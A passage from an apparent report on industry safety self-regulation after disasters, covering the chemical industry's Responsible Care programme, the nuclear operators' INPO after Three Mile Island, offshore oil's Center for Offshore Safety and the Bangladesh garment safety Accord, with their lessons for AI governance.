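This makes membership puzzling, since any member could have left and become a free rider. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, tested two explanations on ten years of data from the chemical industry. Members might have gained something that outsiders did not, such as a better reputation of their own, or they might have stayed to keep alive a programme that helped the whole industry. The evidence fitted the second explanation, which makes members like the four loyal firms in the earlier example.

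King and Lenox found that about 130 of some 1,500 chemical firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, though they owned roughly a third of the plants. Members were larger than non-members, better known, and more dependent on chemicals. The industry's bad name hurts a company like Du Pont more than it hurts a maker of one obscure solvent, so Du Pont may gain from improving the industry's reputation even while hundreds of small firms contribute nothing.

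Members also polluted more than other firms of their size in the same lines of business. They may have joined because they had the most to learn or to hide. Large members could also pressure smaller ones, since chemical companies are one another's best customers, but Barnett and King found only anecdotal evidence of this.

### Members' pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from the federal register and weighted every chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of its size and type would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

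From 1990, members' scores improved slightly more slowly than those of non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither result suggests that the programme made members cleaner.

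A second comparison, of total emissions, supports the same conclusion. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for members. The industry's emissions as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were improving, but at almost the same rate as before the programme existed. King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. The association had not expelled anyone for neglecting the codes, and members graded their own progress. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear operators' stronger scheme, by contrast, had the backing of a federal regulator.

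Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that this comparison may make the programme look worse than it is. If the firms that join are those that find pollution hardest to cut, they will improve slowly with or without the programme. The comparison would instead overstate the programme's benefit if the joiners were going to clean up anyway.

Their solution relies on the whole company joining, while pollution happens at individual plants. Suppose Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, because it has to do much of the work anyway. If Dow joins for that reason, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger try to isolate the effect of membership by comparing plants whose owners were more likely to join for such outside reasons with plants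 whose owners were less likely to. For firms with only one plant, they use other predictors of joining, such as whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began.

Their final results, from 2013, cover 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, and raised pollution relative to the plant's size by 15.1 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase from joining offset roughly four years of decline.

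The method fails if conditions at one plant directly affect pollution at another. If Dow also used its New Jersey technology in Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was. But a company with dirty plants in one state may also run unusually dirty plants elsewhere, which would bias the result the other way. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no difference on average in most of its tests. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore more secure than the finding that it increased pollution.

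### Members' accidents

The programme looks better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants of 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

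In the raw figures, however, member plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). The large benefit appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of firm that joins. According to the corrected model, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, almost four times the rate non-members actually had. Members did run more hazardous plants, but that is a very large difference.

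The estimates are also imprecise. For accidents connected with chemical processes or with the programme's codes, the model predicts a rate of 6.70 per 100 plants without the programme. This exceeds the total of 4.31 for all accidents, which is impossible because these accidents are a subset of that total. The estimates rest on 304 accidents, and the main result is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

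When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That is a fall of a little under 30 percent relative to the raw rate at member plants. This smaller figure is easier to believe, although matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

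Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by what each kind of improvement requires and what the firm gains from it. Safety depends heavily on whether senior managers pay attention to it. Responsible Care required every chief executive to sign a yearly report, and at regional meetings the heads of leading firms pressed laggards to do better. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the firm might get nothing back for cutting chemicals that the law did not restrict. In terms of the earlier example, much of the safety work may have been a precaution worth taking for a firm even if its rivals did not, once somebody had drawn attention to it.

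### A better reputation without cleaner plants

One reason members' accidents stopped hurting rivals, even if members polluted as much as before, is that the codes specified activities but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

The community code, by contrast, required visible action. Companies held thousands of plant tours and told neighbours about the risks, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, a city manager said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." Someone who already knows that a plant handles dangerous chemicals, and has met the people who run it, learns less from a small fire. When an accident did happen, the association helped the company respond quickly and brought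 in experts from other firms. None of these activities changes a plant's routine emissions.

King and Lenox suggest that a common programme can shield careless firms. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Under Responsible Care, a careless firm displays the same principles as a careful one, which makes it harder to single out. After an accident, it can also argue that it was following accepted practice.

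Barnett and King prefer the explanation based on openness, but they did not measure how much any company told its neighbours. Their results would look the same if investors had come to expect the association's lobbying to prevent new laws. The protection also did not extend to the industry's general reputation. In Canada, where the programme was older and had outside verification from 1994, a 1999 survey still found low public confidence. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that investors stopped expecting a member's accident to do much harm to its rivals.

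### The industry's reply

The industry can fairly say that the codes covered more than emissions. According to Nash, researchers who interviewed 16 medium-sized companies in 1995 found that the programme had changed little inside some of them. But virtually all had become more involved with their local communities, and all 16 had begun auditing the companies that transported their chemicals. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues attribute the cut partly to laws and government programmes, but note that even outsiders thought Responsible Care had helped the slower companies make progress.

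The industry also replies that the programme has changed. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, who then ran the programme, answered Lenox's findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to accept outside verification of their security. The American Chemistry Council says it now requires outside audits of the whole programme.

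The tightening had been gradual. Members had no deadline for carrying out the codes until 1996, when the board gave them until the end of 1999. By July 2000, about half had let a review team that included managers from other chemical companies check their systems. The teams checked whether a plan existed but not whether it worked. The chemical distributors' association, which had its own code, was stricter. It expelled three companies in 1995 and later nine more that refused an outside inspection. Nash attributes this strictness to the distributors' suppliers, the large chemical makers, which could stop doing business with a distributor they did not trust.

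Outside certification became compulsory for Responsible Care members in 2005, more than twenty years after Bhopal, and the pressure for it did not come from another disaster on that scale. Quality Digest reports that 87 percent of the programme's requirements went beyond regulation in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002, as the law caught up. Progress had levelled off in some areas, and so few outsiders took the programme seriously that some called for independent oversight. This account is consistent with King's view that research on members' emissions helped bring about the certification requirement.

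Critics had asked for certification, but two studies of the years from 1996 to 2010 found that it had little effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares members' emissions with those of other chemical makers at 821 plants and finds no discernible change on average once certification became compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants of 566 firms and found no significant average effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss, because plants report their emissions every year. Auditors confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution, but they do not require it to pollute less.

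## Mutual inspection: nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The companies that ran American nuclear plants moved much faster than the chemical makers. They set up a joint inspection body within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody.

The accident began on March 28, 1979, with a cooling fault in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, the operators' response made matters worse, and part of the reactor's core melted. Some radioactive gas escaped, but *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) reports that it gave local residents no detectable dose above the natural background. Valves of this kind had already failed eleven times, and the utilities had not told one another about the failures.

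### Nine months from accident to institute

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Kemeny (1979) recalled in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* that its members' views on nuclear power ranged from strongly for to strongly against. In October the Kemeny Commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". It also called for strict government standards and proposed abolishing the five-member board that ran the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

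*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that the NRC also called for redesigned control rooms and better training, inspected plants more often and required utilities to report abnormal events in more detail. These new rules were coming anyway, so the utilities could not have hoped to escape regulation by founding a body of their own. They had more reason to fear that the public and the government would stop letting them run reactors at all.

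Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the transcript of a meeting held three months later. In it, INPO's first chairman, William Lee, said industry leaders had seen the need for such a body in April and May 1979, when the Kemeny Commission had barely begun work. He said they had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned from the accident that this was a mistake. Lee had an interest in presenting INPO as the industry's own idea, but he gave this account within a year of the events, which makes it better evidence than a memoir.

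Little suggests that the industry was moving toward creating INPO before the accident. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on how the industry changed, Joseph Rees found that officials remembered each utility in those years as an "island unto itself". The eleven unshared valve failures fit that description. The accident therefore seems to have been the warning shot that started this cooperation.

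By March 1980, 54 of the 64 eligible utilities had paid their share of an $11 million budget, and none had refused. INPO had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral and the first commander of the nuclear submarine Nautilus. By the end of the year, every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

### Inspectors, grades and a closed room

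The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods as of about 2010 and proposed a similar body for offshore oil. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes. It also matched industry salaries, which a government regulator could not do.

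INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, between 40 and 50 percent a 2, and most of the rest a 3 or a 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

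In 1980 Wilkinson told the NRC that INPO's inspection results would become part of the public record. But INPO came to show the full results only to the inspected utility's chief executive and site managers, and it read out only the grades to the other chief executives. It shared useful lessons with the whole industry after removing the plant's name. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to visitors from another utility, but it also prevents the public from checking the grades.

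In the five-firm example, an agreement failed if members could cheat unseen. INPO's inspections address that problem because people who run reactors can spot neglect that an outsider would miss. Responsible Care never gave chemical executives comparable knowledge of one another's plants. But knowing that a utility is careless does not force it to change, so INPO also depends on embarrassment, insurers and ultimately the NRC. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants.

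### Paying for someone else's accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, American reactor owners help pay for the damage that another owner's accident does to the public. Each owner first buys as much private insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, every owner pays a levy for each of its reactors, up to a fixed limit. Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance and AI that this gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. Devanney, another blogger, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and says it drove utilities to found INPO.

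The levies were probably too small to explain why utilities agreed to inspect one another. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total cover at about $660 million. Roughly $160 million was private insurance, and the rest came from levies of at most $5 million a reactor. A utility with two reactors could therefore lose $10 million through another company's accident, whereas Three Mile Island had cost billions in damage, cleanup and lawsuits. Lee told the NRC that utilities now understood their "interdependence", and mentioned safety and the future of nuclear energy in the country's power supply. A ban on nuclear power after another accident would have cost each owner far more than the levy.

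Congress raised the limit to $63 million a reactor in 1988, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $150 million. So the law gives owners a much stronger reason to watch one another than it did in 1979.

Another kind of insurance gave INPO more direct influence. After the accident, the utilities set up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their own plants and the cost of buying electricity while a reactor was out of action. In 1980 they expected cover of $2 million a week for a year, starting six months after an accident, and half that for a second year. The annual premium was to be about $1.7 million per reactor. From the start, they intended INPO to eventually certify who was eligible.

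By 2010 the insurer's staff could read the grades at INPO's office, though not take copies, and the insurer charged lower premiums to plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and it risked losing its cover. No utility had ever left. These penalties for staying out largely remove the temptation to free ride that the last firm faced in the five-firm example.

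### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known sanction was against Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that the plant was getting worse and told the chief executive. A year later they gave it a 5, and Pate wrote to him that standards were "unacceptably low". The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 over repeated errors by licensed operators. In October, INPO found some improvement and improved the grade from 5 to 4.

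Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with each shift and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. After failing to get the company's managers to act, the engineers told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty, and on March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company's own inquiry collected reports of video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

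The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's letter credits the engineers' reports. The dates support Pate's account, since the plant kept running for fifteen months after receiving INPO's lowest grade. INPO had diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not stop it.

INPO had more effect on what happened next. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that it had not properly reviewed with the panel, and INPO told the board that any improvements were unlikely to last. The next inspection resulted in another rating of 5. The chief executive asked the visiting team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In the January letter, Pate argued that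 moving the same managers into new jobs would change little, and that the company had made scapegoats of its operators while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable.

Pate also asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC. Each of them could hurt Philadelphia Electric in a way INPO could not. Austin replied that the letter raised "no new substantive issues" and that the company was already looking outside for a new head of its nuclear business. Several top executives nevertheless lost their jobs. The plant's owners ended up in court in what Judge Gerry called "a clash among powerful business interests".

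Other utilities learned from Peach Bottom that INPO could help end an executive's career. The case also showed how much INPO's power depended on the NRC. Philadelphia Electric had dismissed INPO's warnings while its reactors were earning money, and it became vulnerable to INPO's pressure only once it needed the NRC's permission to restart them.

### Fewer shutdowns, and who deserves the credit

American reactors became more reliable after 1979. David and colleagues studied unplanned outages at 47 plants, covering 5,349 periods of operation from 1976 to 1991. Most of these outages begin with a scram, the sudden insertion of control rods that stops the nuclear reaction. A scram puts heavy stress on equipment and can turn a small fault into a larger one.

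The simplest measure is the number of unplanned outages per plant each year. It flatters the later years, however, because plants then spent more time switched off, and a reactor that is not running cannot suffer an outage. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of an outage at each moment while a plant was running:

risk = *h*(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*).

Here *h*(*t*) is how the risk normally changes with the time *t* since the last restart, *a* is a separate figure for each plant in each period, and *bx* adjusts for factors such as how recently the plant had refuelled. Comparing a plant's values of *a* across periods shows how much its risk changed. The yearly outage figures below are the study's counts divided by the number of plants and the number of years.

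| Period | Unplanned outages per plant per year | Risk while running, compared with 1976–79 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | about 7.6 | 100 percent |
| 1980–85 | about 5.0 | 80 percent |
| 1986–91 | about 2.8 | 51 percent |

Two features of the fall suggest that reform caused much of it. Plants usually improve fastest when they are new, but these improved faster in their second decade, once the new training and equipment were in place. The number of full-scale control room simulators, for instance, rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. The worst plants also improved the most. The best plants did not get worse, as they should have if some of the improvement at the worst plants was luck evening out.

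The study cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both aimed to reduce scrams and had reason to concentrate on the worst plants, and in the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants closed for years. INPO pressed hardest at Peach Bottom, yet neither reactor there had a significantly lower risk in 1986–91 than before the accident, and both had nearly twice the average risk for those years.

The utilities also had their own reasons to improve. At the 27 plants where the risk clearly fell, they saved about $48 million a year on replacement electricity. Part of the work was therefore a precaution worth taking whatever a firm's rivals did.

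Outages are an imperfect measure of danger. Of the 47 plants, the one with the lowest measured risk before the accident was Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which had the same valve flaw as Unit 2, where the accident happened.

American reactors' output also rose, from a little under 60 percent of the maximum around 1980 to about 90 percent since the early 2000s. The oil spill commission reports a sixfold fall since the 1980s in "collective radiation accident rates", by which it probably means workers' exposure to radiation, a measure INPO tracks. Unlike with Responsible Care, there are no outsiders to compare with INPO's members, because every utility joined.

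### What the inspectors missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure coolant. The acid had been leaking for years, and neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspectors had stopped it. In late 2001 the NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but it let the owner keep the plant running until February. The plant then stayed closed for two years.

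INPO last gave a site a 5, its lowest grade, in the late 1980s, so Davis-Besse cannot have had one while the lid was corroding. Inspectors had seen the trouble at Peach Bottom, and the regulator eventually used its power there, but both safeguards failed at Davis-Besse. Peer inspectors come from the industry they inspect, so if the whole industry has come to regard a small leak as routine, they may too.

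The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and asked whether a body funded by utilities can be impartial. POGO, a watchdog group, is concerned about the regulator. The title of its *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. If a regulator relaxes because an industry body seems to be doing the regulator's work, the industry body loses the regulatory threat that made utilities listen to it.

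### After Chernobyl and Fukushima

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The disaster was worse than Three Mile Island, but it seems to have led to a weaker organization than INPO. In 1989 nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, according to WANO's *Our history*. Its founders wanted a "global INPO", but Blandford and May write that WANO has no real authority and mainly shares information.

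One explanation for WANO's weaker system is that it lacks INPO's incentives. American insurers set premiums partly by INPO's grades, but WANO can offer no comparable financial reward, and no world regulator can close a plant on its evidence. Western operators could also tell themselves that Chernobyl had little to do with them, since their reactors had a different design and stronger containment. Three Mile Island thus led to deeper cooperation than Chernobyl did, because INPO's members all had the same regulator and the same mutual insurer.

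The Japanese industry formed a safety network in December 1999, shortly after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura that killed two workers. In 2005 the network became part of the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, a larger body that also reviewed its members' plants. Neither the institute nor WANO prevented the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and three reactors melted down. Blandford and May say that people had foreseen such a wave but disregarded the possibility. A flood at the Le Blayais plant in France in 1999 had given operators everywhere another warning.

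Japan had peer review before the Fukushima accident, but its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A year after the accident, political disputes were still delaying the creation of an independent regulator. The government created one in September 2012, and two months later the industry replaced its institute with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, modelled on INPO. Most of the country's reactors were idle at the time, so the following years provide little evidence of how well the new institute works.

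### Monopolies first, competitors later

American utilities were hardly rivals in 1979. Most had a monopoly in their own area, and a state agency set their prices. A utility that lent its best operators to INPO did not risk helping another company take its customers.

A utility could also hope to pass the cost on to its customers. Lee reminded the NRC in 1980 that President Carter had urged the agencies that set electricity prices to let utilities recover their safety spending promptly. In the five-firm example, each firm refused to pay 2 for a precaution that saved it 1. If customers repaid 1.8 of the 2, the firm's own cost would be 0.2, and it would take the precaution without any agreement. These favorable conditions make INPO a doubtful model for more competitive industries, including AI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) applies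 INPO's lessons to AI.

Competition came later, from the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the sold plants with changes at the unsold plants over the same years, which removes any trend common to both. The sold plants had, if anything, fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that forced a sudden change in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman also cites research by Davis and Wolfram that found the sold plants' output rose by about 10 percentage points, which must account for part of the industry's climb to 90 percent.

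In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a comment the same year. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that competition made it worse.

Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor is so cheap to operate that a company selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever the reactor has to shut down. This depends on a regulator that will close unsafe plants, and it may not hold for a plant near the end of its life. It also describes a mild form of competition, in which an owner earns more by keeping its reactor running but gains nothing by doing anything before its rivals.

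INPO survived the change, and all 26 operators still belonged to it in 2010. Its survival does not show that competitors would have founded it, because by then it was thirty years old and leaving would have put a company's insurance at risk. Companies that design new kinds of reactor compete for customers and investors, and one of them, TerraPower, has since joined (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News).

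## Disasters followed by weak, late or divided cooperation

American nuclear operators agreed to inspect one another soon after a frightening accident, but they also had a strict regulator, plans for a shared insurer and little competition. Offshore oil companies, clothing brands and electric utilities have had disasters too, but they lacked some of these advantages. Their experience helps show how much a disaster by itself can lead rivals to cooperate on safety.

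### Offshore oil: a safety centre run by the lobby

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it for BP. Eleven workers died, and about five million barrels of oil escaped over nearly three months. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling blamed BP, the rig's owner Transocean, and Halliburton, which had cemented the well with a mixture that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The commission concluded that their mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. Morrison reports in *Blame to go around* that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association and lobbyist, rejected that view.

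BP's competitors suffered whether or not they were to blame. The government temporarily halted deepwater drilling, even on rigs that had nothing to do with BP, and insurers charged up to 50 percent more to cover deepwater rigs. This was a large spillover, in the sense used in the five-firm example, so the companies had a motive to cooperate.

In January 2011 the commission proposed a body modelled on INPO. It would audit companies, reward or punish them, and have them report their scores to their directors and insurers. Outsiders would review its work after five years. The commission suggested that if the body had improved safety by then, the regulator might let only its members drill. The commission insisted that the body be separate from API.

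API had published technical standards since 1924, but it also fought federal safety rules. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes how the regulator proposed in 1991 requiring every offshore operator to have a formal system for managing its risks. API asked it to wait, published a voluntary standard in 1993, and was still arguing in 2009 that such systems should remain voluntary.

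Britain had moved to a similar approach after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Many of the companies drilling in the Gulf already worked that way in the North Sea, where the law required it, but their American trade association kept resisting the same law in the United States. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The US government did not make the systems compulsory until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

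In March 2011 API responded to the commission by creating the Center for Offshore Safety as a unit within API. API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews whatever the Center writes for companies or the public. The Center collects accident data from its members and publishes guidance, so it has reached the first two steps of depth, which are shared information and common standards.

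Commercial auditors check each operator's safety system, and since 2015 the Center has decided which auditors qualify. Delimatsis and colleagues found no rule that keeps these auditors independent of the operators who hire them. The Center does not inspect rigs the way INPO inspects reactors. Only the federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), can fine an oil company or stop its work, and the few records BSEE has published suggest it does so mainly over paperwork. In 2013 it cited twelve operators for failing to complete or submit their audits and ordered five of them to halt operations.

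The audits became more uniform once the Center chose the auditors. But auditors still worked from a checklist, which INPO avoids, and they kept finding the same problems. The third round covered 52 operators' systems. Five recurring weaknesses, including poor hazard analysis and badly maintained equipment, accounted for more than 60 percent of the deficiencies in that round. Half of all deficiencies concerned procedures that a company had written down but was not carrying out properly.

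Most operators never joined the Center. In March 2021 its 18 members included 11 of the about 60 operators working in American waters. The operators that joined were mostly large. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) says that participating companies accounted for two-thirds of offshore production, and World Oil (2022) put the Center's share of the industry's working hours at about 75 percent.

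Small operators had less reason to join the Center, which would have required them to pay dues and hand over their audit results. In 2010 the law also capped an operator's liability for spill damage at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs and cases such as gross negligence. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion but stalled when small operators said they could not afford the insurance. Such an operator can cause far more damage than it will ever pay for. The nuclear operators' insurer made it risky to leave INPO, but an oil company could ignore the Center and keep its insurance.

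Later reviews have been mixed. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) repeated the commission's advice and suggested separating the Center from API and requiring every company working offshore to join it. The Center's director replied, in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, that the Center had made progress in every area the review covered and that essentially every audit used its methods. By 2023 the National Academies saw considerable improvement in the industry's risk management, which they credited partly to the compulsory safety systems. But they found no visible industry-wide commitment to safety and no clear trend in the figures for fires and leaks.

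Issues in Science and Technology's *Ten Years Into the Gulf Research Program* notes that the Gulf has not had another blowout like Macondo. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because under the old rules, the Gulf had also gone 31 years without a major spill before Macondo.

The companies cooperated much better on equipment for sealing a leaking well. In July 2010, three months after the explosion, four of the five largest companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to it. BP said it would join. Helix, a contractor, offered a cheaper system that attracted smaller producers. The industry has since spent billions of dollars on such equipment, which did not exist before the spill.

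Free riding is less of a problem here because the owners can refuse to lend the equipment to a company that has not paid, whereas nobody can stop that company from benefiting when its rivals drill more carefully. Companies can also share a well cap without inspecting each other's operations. The commission warned, however, that both systems were built for a repeat of Macondo. Neither could have sealed the Ixtoc well after its 1979 blowout, because the rig had collapsed on top of it. The commission also said that after the Exxon Valdez spill the industry had promised money for research on spill response and then forgotten about it.

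Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API has more influence than it did before the disaster, since it now helps supervise the rules as well as write them. The Center has lasted more than ten years, but the strength of its penalties depends on the strength of the regulator behind it. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged its two offshore bureaus. Critics quoted in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) say this reverses one of the main reforms that followed the spill.

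### Bangladesh: an agreement waiting for signatures

Western clothing brands own few of the factories that supply them, and several competitors often buy from the same one. When one brand pays for fire doors, its rivals get a safer supplier without paying. If the brand stops buying from the factory instead, the danger remains. In February 2010 a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in Bangladesh killed 21 workers. Some brands said afterwards that they had already noticed the risks and moved their orders elsewhere, but they had not told the other buyers or the authorities.

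*The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, describes what happened next. Both groups helped negotiate the agreement, so they are not neutral about the companies that refused it, but their account gives dates that others can check.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Fire at Garib & Garib kills 21 | Unions and campaigners publish a list of safety demands |
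| December 2010 | Fire at That's It Sportswear kills 29 | Brands, factory owners and unions discuss a joint agreement, but most brands drop out of the drafting |
| March 2012 | | PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signs |
| September 2012 | | The German retailer Tchibo signs |
| November 2012 | Fire at Tazreen Fashions kills at least 112 | No other brand signs |
| April 24, 2013 | Rana Plaza collapses and kills more than 1,100 | About 40 brands agree to sign within a month |

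By the autumn of 2012 the agreement already provided for independent inspections, published results and binding arbitration, but it would take effect only when at least four major buyers had signed. This condition protected the first signatories from paying while their competitors did nothing, but it also meant that the agreement had no force with only two signatures. Gap, which had helped write the text, announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme instead.

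The Tazreen fire shows that even a large disaster may not lead to strong cooperation. It killed at least 112 people at a factory without proper emergency exits. An agreement setting out what brands should do was ready for signature, but Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and the Swiss retailer Migros proposed a vaguer plan with no binding way to settle disputes and no commitment to pay factories enough to make repairs.

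The Rana Plaza building held five garment factories. It collapsed after managers sent workers back inside, even though it had been closed as unsafe. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020), 1,138 workers died, and nearly all the large brands that had bought from the building already had safety standards for suppliers and paid for inspections.

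Brands and unions had already arranged to meet in Geneva five days later to discuss the two competing plans. When they failed to agree on a joint text, the unions issued their own revised version on May 5, called it the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and gave the brands until May 15 to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, said on May 13 that it would sign. Almost forty others followed within days.

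Brands probably responded differently to Rana Plaza mainly because it killed about ten times as many people as Tazreen. But they also faced a public deadline this time, and once H&M committed, smaller brands no longer had to fear being among the few that paid. Nobody can say whether the collapse would have led to the same response without the deadline and H&M's commitment.

The unions made some concessions. A brand that left a factory for refusing to make repairs no longer had to move its orders to another factory in Bangladesh. In return the brands accepted a programme of five years rather than two. They also promised to keep ordering from their main suppliers for at least two years if business allowed, and to make sure that factories could afford the repairs.

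### The Accord and the Alliance

Gap said in May 2013 that it would sign the Accord if the unions changed its process for settling disputes. Under the Accord, a union could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result, and American retailers worried about lawsuits. The unions kept the arbitration clause. In July, Gap, Walmart and 15 other North American companies founded a separate body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

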